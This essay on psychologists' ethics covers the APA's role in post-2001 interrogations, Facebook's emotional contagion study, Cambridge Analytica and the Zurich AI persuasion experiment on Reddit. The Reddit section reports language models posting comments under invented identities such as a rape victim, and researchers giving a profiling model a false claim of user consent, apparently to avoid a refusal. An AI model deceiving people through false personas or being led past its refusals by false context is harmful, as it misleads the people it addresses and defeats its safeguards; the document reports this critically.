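After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American psychologists helped the military and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) interrogate prisoners, and interrogators tortured some of those prisoners. This is psychology's best-documented case of dual use, the use of the same knowledge both to help people and to harm or exploit them. Interrogators wanted to break people down using what clinicians learn about isolation, fear and lack of sleep in order to treat those who suffer from them. The dispute that followed lasted more than a decade and produced the APA's present rule on employers' demands. A psychologist who objected to writing farewell replies for a companion app would have to rely on that rule.

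### The 2002 rule on conflicting orders

Standard 1.02 of the APA code covers conflicts between the code and the law. Under the 2002 version, a psychologist facing such a conflict had to make her commitment to the code known and try to resolve the conflict. If that failed, she could follow the law or another "governing legal authority," which for a military psychologist included her commanders' orders. Critics called this the "Nuremberg defense," after the Nazi officials who pleaded at their trials that they had obeyed orders.

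The APA did not write the rule for interrogators. An ordinary use of it would be a therapist who hands over a patient's records because a judge has ordered it. In 2014 the APA commissioned a review led by David Hoffman, a lawyer at Sidley Austin. The *Independent Review Report to APA* (2015), usually known as the Hoffman report, concluded that the APA had made the important changes before September 2001. Its leaders had decided in the 1990s that their ethics program treated psychologists too harshly, and they worried about lawsuits from members they had punished. But Hoffman also found that somebody had raised the Nuremberg problem with APA officials during the revision, and that the officials had not followed it up.

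### Psychologists at Guantánamo Bay and in the CIA

In 2002 the Army sent John Leso, a psychologist and reserve major, to the US prison at Guantánamo Bay. He became the first psychologist on its behavioral science consultation team, a unit that advised interrogators. According to a 2008 report by the Senate Armed Services Committee, Leso and a psychiatrist wrote a memo that October proposing three levels of pressure. The harshest included strict isolation and daily twenty-hour interrogations. They also warned that such methods could do lasting harm and that building rapport with prisoners worked better. Interrogators later used many of the techniques on Mohammed al-Qahtani, whom they suspected of having planned to join the September 11 hijackers. In 2009 Susan Crawford, the Pentagon official in charge of the military trials, concluded that his treatment amounted to torture.

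The CIA hired two former Air Force psychologists, James Mitchell and Bruce Jessen. Both had worked in SERE training (survival, evasion, resistance and escape), which exposes American soldiers to some of what an enemy might do to them in captivity. Mitchell and Jessen adapted these methods for use on real prisoners. One of the methods was waterboarding, which makes a person feel he is drowning. The Senate Intelligence Committee reported in 2014 that the psychologists' company had received $81 million before the CIA ended its contract in 2009.

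In 2003, some people inside the CIA objected that Mitchell's work was unethical. Mel Gravitz, a psychologist who had long worked for the agency, then wrote an opinion that favored interpreting the APA code "flexibly" and giving weight to an ethical obligation to protect the nation. Hoffman's team learned that the opinion allowed Mitchell to continue.

Government lawyers also gave the experts a legal function. In 2002 the Justice Department advised the CIA that physical pain counted as torture only if it was as severe as the pain of a serious injury such as organ failure. Psychological methods counted only if interrogators intended to cause severe mental pain, and interrogators could show they lacked this intent by consulting experts. A psychologist's presence could therefore protect the interrogator from prosecution, whether or not it helped the prisoner. Hoffman found no evidence that APA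 officials had this reasoning in mind.

### The task force of 2005

In November 2004 the New York Times published allegations from a leaked Red Cross report that psychologists at Guantánamo had taken part in coercion "tantamount to torture." Within days, APA officials were planning a task force, which met for two and a half days in June 2005. It concluded that psychologists could ethically advise interrogators but could take no part in torture or in cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment. It also said they should try to keep interrogation methods "safe, legal, ethical and effective." The APA's board adopted the task force's report in an emergency session less than a week later.

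Hoffman's reconstruction shows how that result came about. APA members and divisions had nominated 111 psychologists, about 70 percent of them from outside the military and government, but the selection committee gave six of the nine voting seats to people who worked for the Defense Department. Stephen Behnke, the APA's ethics director, drafted the report. He and the task force's non-voting chair both conceded that he also wrote nearly all the emails she sent to members in her own name. Colonel Morgan Banks, a senior Army psychologist on the task force, proposed the "safe, legal, ethical and effective" formula, which he had taken from a draft Defense Department policy he wrote with Debra Dunivin, the lead psychologist supporting interrogations at Guantánamo. Dunivin's husband, Russ Newman, was a senior APA executive who attended the meeting and spoke against stricter guidelines. The APA did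 not disclose this conflict of interest.

Michael Wessells, a Columbia University professor who worked with children in war zones, wanted the report to adopt definitions from the Geneva Conventions. The Defense Department members said they could not publicly oppose their own government. Its lawyers had defined torture so narrowly that a ban on it prohibited very little. Behnke's draft would have barred psychologists from advising on techniques that caused psychological distress, with a large exception for preventing violence. Banks replaced that paragraph with a handwritten one that asked psychologists only to be "mindful" that a prisoner might have done nothing wrong and might know nothing useful.

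Wessells and the two other voting members from outside the department went along with the report. They later described intense group pressure. Behnke had also promised a casebook with specific examples in four to six months. When Wessells learned six months later that no one had started on it, he resigned.

Hoffman concluded that APA officials had "colluded" with Defense Department officials to produce loose guidelines that constrained the department no more than its own rules did. He found that the APA officials mainly wanted to win the department's favor, but also wanted good publicity and unrestricted growth for the profession. He found no evidence that they knew of an existing program of abusive interrogation, but concluded that they had strong reasons to suspect abuse and deliberately avoided finding out. For the next three years, according to Hoffman, Behnke cleared the APA's public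 statements on the subject with Banks before their release and worked with military officials to defeat stricter resolutions in the APA's governing council.

### From a member vote to a ban

Some members then bypassed the leadership and forced a ballot by petition. In September 2008 they won by 8,792 votes to 6,157. Their resolution barred psychologists from working in places that held people in violation of international law or the US Constitution, unless they worked directly for the prisoners or for an independent human rights body. The resolution did not amend the ethics code, so the APA could not punish a member for ignoring it.

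The enforceable rule changed later, in February 2010, when the APA's council amended standard 1.02. Critics had feared that under the old wording a psychologist could rely on the Bush administration's legal findings to excuse abuse, Inside Higher Ed reported at the time. Physicians for Human Rights, which had campaigned against that wording since 2006, welcomed the amendment. The *2010 Amendments to the 2002 Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code* (2010) took effect on 1 June of that year and also changed standard 1.03, which covers employers' demands.

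| Standard | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1.02, conflicts with the law | Try to resolve the conflict; if that fails, the psychologist "may adhere to" the law | From June 2010: take "reasonable steps" to resolve it consistently with the code; never use the standard to justify "violating human rights" |
| 1.03, conflicts with an employer | Resolve the conflict in line with the code "to the extent feasible" | From June 2010: the same duties and the same limit as in 1.02 |
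| 3.04, avoiding harm | No mention of torture | From January 2017: a new part (b) forbids taking part in torture or "cruel, inhuman, or degrading" behavior |

The APA's own announcement, reprinted by Ethical Psychology (2011), acknowledged that under the old wording psychologists could apparently follow the law or an organization's demands once their attempts to resolve a conflict had failed. After 2010, an order alone was no longer an excuse. The current text, which appears in SIOP's *Ethics Code Excerpts* (2020), still does not explain what a psychologist should do when reasonable steps fail and the conflict falls short of a human rights violation. A later revision could also undo the change. LoCicero (2020), in *A Few Thoughts in Response to the Proposed APA Ethical Principles*, argued that principles the APA proposed that year would again let psychologists follow orders to violate human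 rights.

For a psychologist at a company, the amendment to standard 1.03 matters more than the one to 1.02, because a manager's demand is not a law. The old phrase "to the extent feasible" would have let her argue that following the code was not feasible in her job. The new wording makes that argument harder, although it still requires her to take only reasonable steps.

The APA changed course completely only after Hoffman's review. The APA opened all its files to his team, which read more than 50,000 documents and interviewed 148 people. When the report came out in July 2015, the APA removed Behnke, and several other senior officials left. Psychiatric News quoted Nadine Kaslow, a former APA president, apologizing for psychologists' involvement in abusive interrogations and "for us not listening to the critics." Kenneth Pope notes in his critical history, *A Human Rights and Ethics Crisis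 Facing the World's Largest Organization*, that the APA acknowledged a "stain on our collective integrity."

In August 2015 the American Psychological Association's council voted 157 to 1 to bar psychologists from national security interrogations. By the end of that year the military had withdrawn psychologists from work with prisoners at Guantánamo. A year after the vote, the council added standard 3.04(b) to the association's code, effective January 2017. The standard defines torture as the intentional infliction of severe physical or mental pain or suffering, in words close to those of the United Nations Convention Against Torture. Wessells had asked for roughly this kind of definition eleven years earlier.

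### What happened to Leso, Mitchell and Jessen

Complaints about individual psychologists had begun well before these reforms. Two psychologists filed complaints against Leso with the APA, Alice Shaw in 2006 and Trudy Bond in April 2007. According to the Harvard Human Rights Clinic's *Psychologists Demand Accountability for Torture From APA Ethics Committee*, the APA acknowledged neither. Bond refiled hers in September 2007, and the APA acknowledged it the following February. The clinic says declassified documents show that interrogators used many of the techniques on al-Qahtani under Leso's direct supervision.

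The APA closed the case on 31 December 2013, almost seven years after Bond first filed. In a letter obtained by The Guardian, it said it could not proceed with formal charges but did not deny that Leso had taken part in al-Qahtani's interrogation. The American Psychological Association (2014) attributed the delay to difficulty getting relevant information, and listed the Senate committee's report and several other inquiries among the material it had reviewed.

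Truthout's *US Psychology's Misplaced Priorities* identifies two weaknesses in the APA's account. The ethics office relied on unnamed people with access to classified material, who reported "no evidence of wrongdoing and affirmative evidence of safeguarding detainees," and it closed the case before the Ethics Committee could review it. Outsiders cannot tell whether the unnamed people were right, or whether any of them had worked with Leso.

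Hoffman concluded that the APA had improperly handled complaints against prominent national security psychologists to protect them from censure. In one case, the APA's investigator believed that Michael Gelles, a Navy psychologist who later sat on the 2005 task force, had committed a violation during an espionage investigation. Behnke took over the case while she was away, and the Ethics Committee then unanimously cleared Gelles. The APA also dismissed, without investigating it, a complaint against Larry James, an Army psychologist who had served at Guantánamo after Leso.

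State boards did no more than the APA. Leso had a New York licence, and in 2010 Steven Reisner, a psychologist who had led much of the criticism of the APA, filed a complaint with the state's Office of Professional Discipline. The office declined to investigate because it did not consider Leso's work at Guantánamo the practice of psychology under state law. Reisner sued, and in 2011 a judge dismissed the case because the decision had not injured him personally. Leso had gone to Guantánamo as a psychologist and advised interrogators on the basis of his training. If that was not practicing psychology, a board could easily reach the same conclusion about a clinician who designs a chatbot's personality.

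Mitchell left the APA in 2006, so it could no longer expel him. In 2010 another psychologist complained about him to the Texas board, which had licensed him. The APA wrote to the board that it would expel a member if such allegations proved true. The board dismissed the complaint in February 2011 because it found too little evidence that Mitchell had broken its rules. Much of the relevant evidence was still classified, and the Senate did not publish its account of the CIA program until late 2014.

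Former prisoners got further in court than complainants had with the professional bodies. In October 2015 the American Civil Liberties Union sued Mitchell and Jessen on behalf of two men whom the CIA had held and the family of Gul Rahman, who had died in CIA custody. The parties settled on confidential terms in August 2017, less than three weeks before the trial. In a joint statement, the two psychologists acknowledged that they had worked with the CIA on a program that contemplated coercive methods, but denied responsibility for what had happened to the plaintiffs.

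The same suit would probably fail today. The plaintiffs relied on the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners sue in US courts over certain violations of international law. In June 2026 the Supreme Court limited the statute to a small number of violations, such as piracy. Because of that ruling, an appeals court threw out a $42 million verdict on 28 August 2026 against CACI, a contractor that provided interrogators at the Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq, according to the Center for Constitutional Rights, which had brought the case (*Following Radical Supreme Court Ruling, Appeals Court Strikes Down Historic Verdict*, 2026).

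### The military psychologists' reply

Many military psychologists think the Hoffman report treated them unjustly. In *Hoffman Independent Review*, the Society for Military Psychology, a division of the APA, describes a task force report that its leaders sent to the APA's board. The task force report questioned the accuracy and completeness of the Hoffman review, which had cost almost $5 million. The society called the resulting policy changes reactive and aggressive, and objected that they kept psychologists out of work meant to reduce threats to the country.

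The dispute centers on what the military's own rules required in 2005. Hoffman considered it damning that the APA matched its guidelines to Defense Department policy, because he read that policy as too general to rule out methods such as stress positions and sleep deprivation. His critics reply that the military had already forbidden abuse by then, so matching its policy did not help abusers. Banks told Hoffman's team that some stress positions, such as holding a push-up, could be safe, which supports Hoffman's reading. But Hoffman's team had no subpoena power or security clearance, and he acknowledged that it had limited access to Defense Department documents and staff.

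Banks, Dunivin and James, all retired colonels, sued for defamation over the report (Jenkins and Forrest, *En Banc Opening Brief of Appellants*, 2024). They filed the case in Washington in 2017 against Hoffman, his firm and the APA. They claim that the report falsely accused them of promoting torture, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (*Banks v. Hoffman*, 2023). The trial court dismissed the case under a local law that lets judges end meritless suits over public debate early. A panel of the appeals court reversed that ruling in 2023, but the full court set the panel's decision aside, and in November 2025 it upheld the law.

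On 15 May 2026 a panel again revived the suit and sent it back for discovery, when each side must hand over evidence. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2026), which supports the defendants, the panel focused on whether a reasonable juror could read a March 2005 guidance document for psychologists as contradicting the Hoffman report. The panel left the trial court to decide whether each plaintiff counts as a public official. Any who do must also prove that the defendants knew their statements were false or had serious doubts about them.

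The committee argues that honestly choosing between possible readings of an ambiguous document cannot meet that test. The defendants asked the full court to rehear the case. The committee's account, last updated with its brief of 18 June 2026, lists no ruling on that request. No court has decided whether the report was accurate.

Some of Hoffman's findings do not depend on how one reads the military's rules. The makeup of the task force, Newman's undisclosed conflict of interest and the emails that Behnke wrote for the chair would show a compromised process even if the 2005 guidance had banned every abusive technique by name. Such a ban would most weaken the finding that APA officials left room for abuse.

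### Whether a psychologist in the room restrains abuse

Behnke and Banks defended the policy mainly by arguing that psychologists kept prisoners safe. People with complete control over others tend to use more and more force unless someone stops them. Psychologists know about this tendency, called behavioral drift, and can watch for it. In SERE training, where instructors play captors, Banks and others considered a psychologist's supervision essential because even instructors who are only pretending can go too far. If psychologists had refused to work at Guantánamo, the argument goes, the interrogations would have continued without anyone trained to notice the danger.

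Hoffman accepted part of this argument. He thought it reasonable that psychologists would be among the best candidates to monitor interrogators, but he objected that the task force also wanted them to make interrogations "effective." The same person would have to help the interrogator get answers and tell him when to stop, without any clear external limit to point to. SERE training does not have this problem, because nobody fears an attack if a soldier playing a prisoner keeps quiet. Hoffman also observed that the task force could have limited psychologists to monitoring safety if that had been the only reason for having them there. Gelles pointed out that this would have kept them from advising on interrogations as they do for the police. Neither APA nor military officials wanted such a limit.

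The interrogation of al-Qahtani supplies evidence for both sides. According to the interrogation log, leaked in 2005, Leso suggested putting him in a swivel chair to keep him awake. Leso had warned in his memo that harsh methods could do lasting harm, but he had no power to end the interrogation and worked for the people who ran it. Gelles, who worked for the Navy's criminal investigation service, objected to the plans for the same prisoner. His superiors took the objection to Alberto Mora, the Navy's chief lawyer, whose protests helped persuade the defense secretary to withdraw his approval of the harshest techniques in January 2003.

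Gelles did more good by staying in government than he could have done by resigning, probably because he reported to a separate agency whose leaders could raise concerns with the Pentagon's top officials. One success does not show that staying usually works, and Gelles himself doubted that psychologists were especially well suited to monitoring interrogators.

Refusing to take part also has drawbacks. The 2015 policy barred military psychologists from treating prisoners at Guantánamo as well as from advising interrogators, and in 2018 the council rejected a proposal to let them provide treatment again. Supporters of the proposal argued that the ban deprived prisoners of care, while opponents thought prisoners could not trust a therapist who worked for their captors.

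### What carries over to a company

The Defense Department was both the psychologists' employer and their client, and the prisoner who bore the harm was neither. A companion app has the same structure, because the company pays for the psychologist's advice and the user bears its effects. The 2005 task force recognized "ethical obligations to individuals" who are not a psychologist's clients, and cited standard 3.04 as a source of those obligations. That gives some support to the broad reading of 3.04, which would protect chatbot users. The support is limited because a psychologist at Guantánamo knew exactly who the prisoner was, and because the APA withdrew the task force's report in 2013.

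The task force also rejected an argument that AI companies might use. Kirk Hubbard, a CIA psychologist, had claimed in 2004 that the code should not apply to national security work because it was written with patients in mind. The task force replied that the code binds psychologists whenever they act as psychologists. This made little practical difference, because the guidelines that followed required no more than the employer already did. An APA guideline on chatbots would have the same weakness if it only required psychologists to follow AI companies' own safety policies.

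The APA's own interests are harder to judge from outside. The Defense Department was one of the largest employers of psychologists and provided many millions of dollars in grants and contracts. It had also trained some psychologists to prescribe psychiatric drugs, which raised the profession's standing. The APA was able to defy the department, and until 2004 it refused the department's advertisements because the military discriminated against gay men and lesbians. But in 2005 the department was deciding how large a role psychologists would have in interrogations, and APA officials did not want to lose the leading role to psychiatrists.

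AI companies employ far fewer psychologists than the Defense Department, but they too can offer the profession funding and a say in a new field. The APA's joint work with OpenAI is one example. Nothing like Behnke's emails has come to light in that relationship. The cases are still worth comparing because APA officials in 2005 saw good relations with the department as good for psychology, and so may not have felt that they were giving anything up.

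The American Psychiatric Association and the American Medical Association took a firmer position in 2006, declaring that their members should not take part directly in interrogations. The Pentagon responded by announcing that it would try to use psychologists instead of psychiatrists. An AI company could switch even more easily to staff who have no professional code.

Secrecy weakens enforcement in both settings. Before the task force met, Jean Maria Arrigo, one of its members from outside the military, asked whether a professional association could realistically enforce guidelines on classified work. Gerald Koocher, the APA's president-elect, dismissed the question. The Leso case later supported her concern, because the APA relied on people it could not name. A board investigating a chatbot would need training data, test results and internal messages, which companies normally treat as confidential.

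### Where the comparison breaks down

Engagement tuning is usually legal, whereas torture is a crime under US and international law. The harm from tuning is also less severe for each person and much harder to trace to one decision, and users, unlike prisoners, can leave by deleting the app. Standard 3.04(b) therefore does not apply to companion chatbots, and the human rights clause in standards 1.02 and 1.03 would apply only in extreme cases. A complaint about a chatbot would have to rest on the code's general duties, and a psychologist could fairly argue that the profession had never told her where the limit was.

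The law against torture also did not lead any APA body or state board to discipline Leso, Mitchell or Jessen. Government lawyers had defined the crime so narrowly that interrogators could claim to be acting within the law. If professional bodies did not act when the harm was this grave, they are unlikely to discipline behavioral scientists for prolonging users' chats with an AI unless their rules become much more specific.

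In other ways a company is easier to hold to account than an army or a spy agency. A psychologist at a company may lose her job for refusing a manager's request, but she is not disobeying a military order. A company can keep its data confidential but cannot classify it, and a court or regulator can demand to see it. The CIA agreed to cover legal costs for Mitchell and Jessen's company. A private employer can make a similar promise to its staff, but it cannot offer them the government's protection from lawsuits.

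## Experiments and data collection without users' consent: Facebook, Cambridge Analytica and Reddit

The APA code does not require users' consent for writing a companion app's farewell replies, but it may require consent for testing them, because trying two farewells on randomly chosen users closely resembles research. Companies run such tests all the time but rarely call them research. Facebook published one of its tests in a scientific journal in 2014, and the reaction showed that questions about consent in product experiments were largely unsettled.

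### Facebook's test of emotional posts

For one week in January 2012, Facebook withheld some posts from the News Feeds of 689,003 people. The News Feed shows users their friends' posts, and an algorithm always chooses which ones appear because there are too many to read. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) describes the experiment, which changed that selection to test whether people catch emotions from posts alone.

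Software classed a post as positive if it contained at least one word from a list of positive words, and classed negative posts the same way. The feed omitted some of friends' positive posts for one group of users and some of their negative posts for another. Each such post had a 10 to 90 percent chance of being omitted whenever the user loaded the feed, depending on the user's ID. For two control groups, the feed omitted a similar share of posts chosen at random. The omitted posts stayed visible on the friends' own pages, and the experiment did not affect direct messages. About 155,000 people in each group posted something that week, and the researchers compared the words these people used.

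When Facebook showed people fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own posts fell by 0.1 percentage points and the share of negative words rose by 0.04. When it showed them fewer negative posts, negative words fell by 0.07 points and positive words rose by 0.06. The largest of these changes amounts to one word in a thousand. Kramer and colleagues argued that even the smallest effect would have meant hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day across Facebook in early 2013. But word counts can't establish that anyone felt sadder, since people may match their friends' tone without sharing their mood.

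Kramer and colleagues also described the experiment as one of Facebook's tests of whether emotional posts were "more engaging." Users shown fewer positive posts wrote 3.3 percent fewer words than their control group, and users shown fewer negative posts wrote 0.3 percent fewer than theirs. A product team would probably care more about that drop in writing than about the change in users' emotional words.

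Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion*, a section of a textbook on digital research, identifies two main complaints about the Facebook study. Users had given no consent beyond accepting Facebook's terms of service, and nobody outside the company had properly reviewed the study's ethics. The paper reporting the study said that users gave informed consent by agreeing to the Data Use Policy when they created an account. That stretches the term a long way, because informed consent normally means that people know what a study will do to them and can refuse, and these users knew nothing about the study.

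### Cornell's reasons for not reviewing it

Adam Kramer worked for Facebook, Jeffrey Hancock was a professor at Cornell University, and Jamie Guillory was Hancock's graduate student at the time. Cornell has an institutional review board (IRB), a committee that must approve certain research on people before it starts. In a statement reproduced in TagTeam's *Parsing The Facebook Study's Authorship and Review*, the university said that Facebook had conducted the research independently and that Hancock had seen only the results, not the data. The board therefore concluded that he was "not directly engaged in human research" and that it had nothing to review.

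Susan Fiske, the Princeton psychologist who edited the paper for the journal, had been given a slightly different account. She told Retraction Watch, a site that follows problems in published research, that the researchers' revision letter claimed Cornell's approval for a "pre-existing dataset." When somebody else has already collected the data, the board considers only the analysis. Fiske understood that Facebook had reviewed the study too, "in some unspecified way."

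Cornell said that its two researchers had taken part in initial discussions, analyzed results and helped to write the paper. The paper credits all three authors with designing the research, which sounds like more than initial discussions. Either way, Cornell's decision depended on who held the data, so a professor could help plan an experiment on hundreds of thousands of people without being subject to the rules, as long as the company ran it and kept the data.

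In July 2014 the journal published an expression of concern, a formal warning to readers that falls short of a retraction. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, editor-in-chief Verma acknowledged that Facebook was not required to follow the federal rules on research and defended the decision to publish. But Verma also wrote that Facebook's data collection may not have been fully consistent with the principles of informed consent and allowing people to opt out. Verma did not blame any of the authors, and Cornell stood by its decision. Some critics had wanted a retraction, according to Relias Media's *Social Media Study Faces Storm*. Facebook later admitted that it had gone about the study in the wrong way and set up an internal review process for its research.

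### Why the same test is research in one place and routine in another

The Common Rule, the main set of US rules on research with people, requires approval from an institutional review board (IRB) for most studies and informed consent from most participants. It applies to publicly funded research, largely because it grew out of abuses in such research. In the Tuskegee study, for example, the US Public Health Service left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. As Social Science Space's *On the ethics of Facebook and drawing the right conclusions* (2014) explains, the rule does not cover a private company that spends its own funds, although many universities apply it to all their research on people.

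The Common Rule also defines research narrowly, as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge. A company testing which button works best on its own site is not trying to produce such knowledge. KevinMD (2014), a medical commentary site, gives the example of Google, which once ran 41 experiments to find the shade of blue that made users most likely to click on advertisements. Its article argues that Facebook got into trouble because it tried to answer a scientific question and published the answer, and that a purely internal study of how to manipulate users' emotions would have caused no controversy.

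Publishing the experiment exposed Facebook to controversy, but the Common Rule would not have bound the company either way, because it paid for the experiment itself. Publication mattered because it brought in a university and a journal whose policy is to follow the rule. This creates a perverse incentive, since a company can avoid the criticism that publishing invites by keeping its findings to itself.

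If a university team wanted to test the "one more thing" farewell on a thousand paid volunteers, its IRB would normally expect a consent form, a way to withdraw and an explanation afterwards. A companion-app company could test the same line on a million users without any of these. The company's test is probably riskier for each person, because its users may be attached to their companions, while the volunteers' companions would be new to them. The legal difference depends on who pays for the test and what the results are for, neither of which has much to do with risk.

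One practical reason to leave product tests out of ethics review is that a large company may run thousands a year, most of them about matters like button colors, and a committee that had to approve each one would spend most of its time on trivia. Consumer and privacy laws still apply to the tests. Some private testing, notably trials of drugs and medical devices, also needs a committee's approval regardless of who funds it. Trials of a chatbot sold as a treatment for depression might therefore need IRB approval, while tests of a companion app that depressed people use for the same purpose would not.

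The APA code does not clearly fill the gap for psychologists. Its standard 8.05 lets them skip consent for a few kinds of research that should cause no distress or harm, such as anonymous questionnaires, and also "where otherwise permitted by law or federal or institutional regulations." A psychologist who tests farewells could argue that the law permits her A/B test because no law forbids it. A critic could answer that the phrase covers only rules that deliberately allow researchers to skip consent, as the Common Rule sometimes does, not the absence of a prohibition. The critic's reading makes better sense of the standard, since otherwise psychologists would need consent only where the law already demanded it. Still, a psychologist facing a complaint could reasonably rely on the looser reading until the APA clarified the text.

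The APA Ethics Code does not define research, which affects users' protection from harm as well as their consent. If an A/B test counts as research, its users are participants, whom standard 3.04 clearly protects, but the standard may not cover them if the test counts as routine product work. The fact that a company calls such studies "tests" should not settle the matter, but a licensing board would have little other basis for a decision.

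### Aleksandr Kogan and Cambridge Analytica

Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist, collected data rather than running an experiment. He was a senior research associate in Cambridge University's psychology department when he gave evidence to Parliament's Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee in 2018. His project drew on work by David Stillwell and Michal Kosinski of the university's Psychometrics Centre, who had shown that Facebook data could reveal aspects of personality. Fortune (2018) reports that Kogan, who did not belong to the center, decided to capitalize on their research. He formed the company Global Science Research with Joseph Chancellor, a postdoctoral researcher who later worked for Facebook.

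The most detailed official account of what happened next comes from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices. Kogan's app paid Facebook users a small fee to answer personality questions and collected the pages they had "liked." It also collected the likes of their friends, who had not taken the survey or been asked for permission. Facebook announced in April 2014 that it would end such access to friends' data but let existing apps keep it for another year. Kogan kept the access by reusing an app he already had.

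In the summer of 2014 the app collected the profile data of 250,000 to 270,000 users in the United States and 50 to 65 million of their friends, at least 30 million of whom were identifiable American consumers. Kogan and Cambridge Analytica, a political data firm, used the answers and likes to train an algorithm that scored people's personalities. They then matched the scores to US voter records so that the firm could profile voters and target advertisements.

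Almost half of the app's users at first refused to share their Facebook profiles. The app then began showing a message that it would not "download your name or any other identifiable information." The FTC alleged that this was false, because the app collected each user's Facebook ID, which links to a profile showing the user's name, along with gender, birthdate, location and list of friends. A psychologist who designs studies would recognize this as using a false assurance to overcome participants' hesitation about a risk.

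Kogan said in his defense that he had kept his university and commercial work separate. *Cambridge researcher revealed he had access to 'very sensitive, private' Facebook messages*, in the Cambridge student newspaper Varsity, quotes his account of a university project that collected private messages from 1,000 to 2,000 people in 2014. He said that a university committee had approved the project, that every user had explicitly consented, and that the commercial work used a different database. The separation was less clear to the app's users. Varsity's *Cambridge calls on Facebook to hand over information about academic's role* reports that, according to Facebook, the app's first description called it part of a research program in Cambridge's psychology department. The app's terms later changed to say that users were letting Kogan sell their data, and Facebook said he had not told the company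 about the change.

Kogan told Parliament that Cambridge had reviewed and approved his academic work, but Research Live's *Researcher in Facebook scandal questioned in parliament* cites correspondence showing that the university's ethics committee rejected one of his proposals in 2015. The committee said that Facebook's approach to consent "falls far below the ethical expectations of the university." This was a good reason to reject the proposal, but the app had harvested its data the summer before. A university committee reviews university projects, so Kogan could collect the same kind of data through a company without asking it.

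The University of Cambridge was warned about Kogan in 2015, when Bill Cooke, a management professor at the University of York, asked Cambridge to investigate him, according to Times Higher Education's *Cambridge response to Facebook data scandal ‘inadequate’*. In March 2018, after the story had become front-page news, Cambridge was asking Facebook for information about Kogan's role. Both the university and the Psychometrics Centre said they had not known about the data-harvesting app until then, but Fortune found that both had known something of Kogan's activities.

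The FTC acted against Kogan personally. In July 2019 it announced a settlement that forbids him to make false statements about how he collects, uses, shares or sells personal information, and requires him to delete the data and any work derived from it. The commission gave its final approval that December (Bloomberg Law, *FTC Approves Settlement With Former Cambridge Analytica CEO*, 2019). The order included no fine, but each violation could cost Kogan up to $42,530. Facebook paid $5 billion in a related case, and Cambridge Analytica went bankrupt.

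An FTC order against a named person still binds him when he changes employers, much as a professional duty does. But the FTC's case against Kogan rested on what the app told its users. In its complaint, the commission mentions the tens of millions of users' friends, who were told nothing, mostly to show the scale of the data collection. Its case would have been much weaker if the app had asked for profile data without promising anything. A behavioral scientist at a chatbot company therefore takes a personal legal risk by lying to users about their data, but usually not by telling them nothing.

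Psychology's own institutions did much less. Academic researchers in Britain do not have to join the register of practitioner psychologists, so there was no obvious licence to revoke. The psychologist Tom Stafford recalled in The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, that British psychology had been "mostly silent" when the news first broke in 2015, and wondered whether the profession had kept up with the ethics of large data sets.

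Kogan sued Facebook for defamation over its claim that he had lied about his reasons for gathering data, Varsity reported. He also told Parliament that the data was worth "literally nothing" for targeting advertisements, since Facebook offered better tools. He may be right, and if so Cambridge Analytica probably changed few votes with the data, but the app would still have misled the people who used it.

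### AI-written comments on a debate forum

The third case was an experiment on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, which has almost four million members. People there post an opinion and invite others to argue against it, and a poster who reconsiders awards a "delta" to the comment that changed her mind. Between November 2024 and March 2025, a team that said it came from the University of Zurich posted comments written by language models, using accounts that looked like those of ordinary members.

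The team described its method in an unpublished draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). A model first excluded posts that required knowledge of events after 2023. The system then randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three conditions. In the personalization condition, a second model read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and political leanings. Models wrote sixteen candidate replies, another model compared them in a knockout tournament, and an account posted the winner, usually about fifteen minutes after the system picked up the post. The researchers said one of them had checked every comment for harm.

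| Condition | What shaped the reply | Comments that won a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalization | The post and the author's inferred traits | 18% | 13–25% |
| Generic | The post alone | 17% | 12–23% |
| Community aligned | The post, with a model trained on comments that had won deltas | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human baseline | Other members' direct replies | 3% | 2–3% |

The team concluded that its models were three to six times as persuasive as people. The researchers built demographic profiles of strangers to personalize some replies, but these won deltas at almost the same rate as generic ones, and the intervals overlap almost completely. The table therefore does not support the public's assumption that profiling made the comments more effective. Large experiments with recruited participants have likewise found that personalization adds less to a model's persuasiveness than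 training and prompting do.

The comparison with humans is shaky as well. The team commented on 1,061 posts but analyzed only 478, because the others had since been deleted. People who disliked the replies may have been more likely to delete their posts. *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person*, in the University of Melbourne's Pursuit, also criticizes the team for not controlling for trolls, other bots or the workings of the delta system. Members give deltas partly out of courtesy to people who seem to have made an effort, so a delta doesn't necessarily show a lasting change of mind.

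A larger problem is that the comments contained lies. Some were written as if by a rape victim, a trauma counselor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), the post in which the forum's moderators revealed the study. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* found another account that claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analyzed 1,532 of the comments, which Reddit had allowed the moderators to release. Of these, 43 percent claimed an identity or personal experience for the commenter, and 46 percent referred to the identity of the person addressed or of others. About two-thirds did at least one of these. A member who awarded a delta may have been moved by a survivor's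 invented testimony, so the experiment cannot show how persuasive an AI's honest arguments are.

The researchers also told the profiling model that the users had given informed consent and agreed to donate their data, although none of them had. 404 Media published these instructions in *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The researchers presumably added the false claim so that the model would not refuse.

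### What the Zurich committee advised

Unlike Facebook's experiment, the Reddit experiment went before an ethics committee. The University of Zurich told Retraction Watch (*AI-Reddit study leader gets warning*, 2025) that its arts and social sciences committee had reviewed the proposal in April 2024, as one of four studies on using AI to reduce political polarization. The committee called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules in full. The researchers told no one on the forum about the experiment until they had finished, although the forum bans undisclosed AI.

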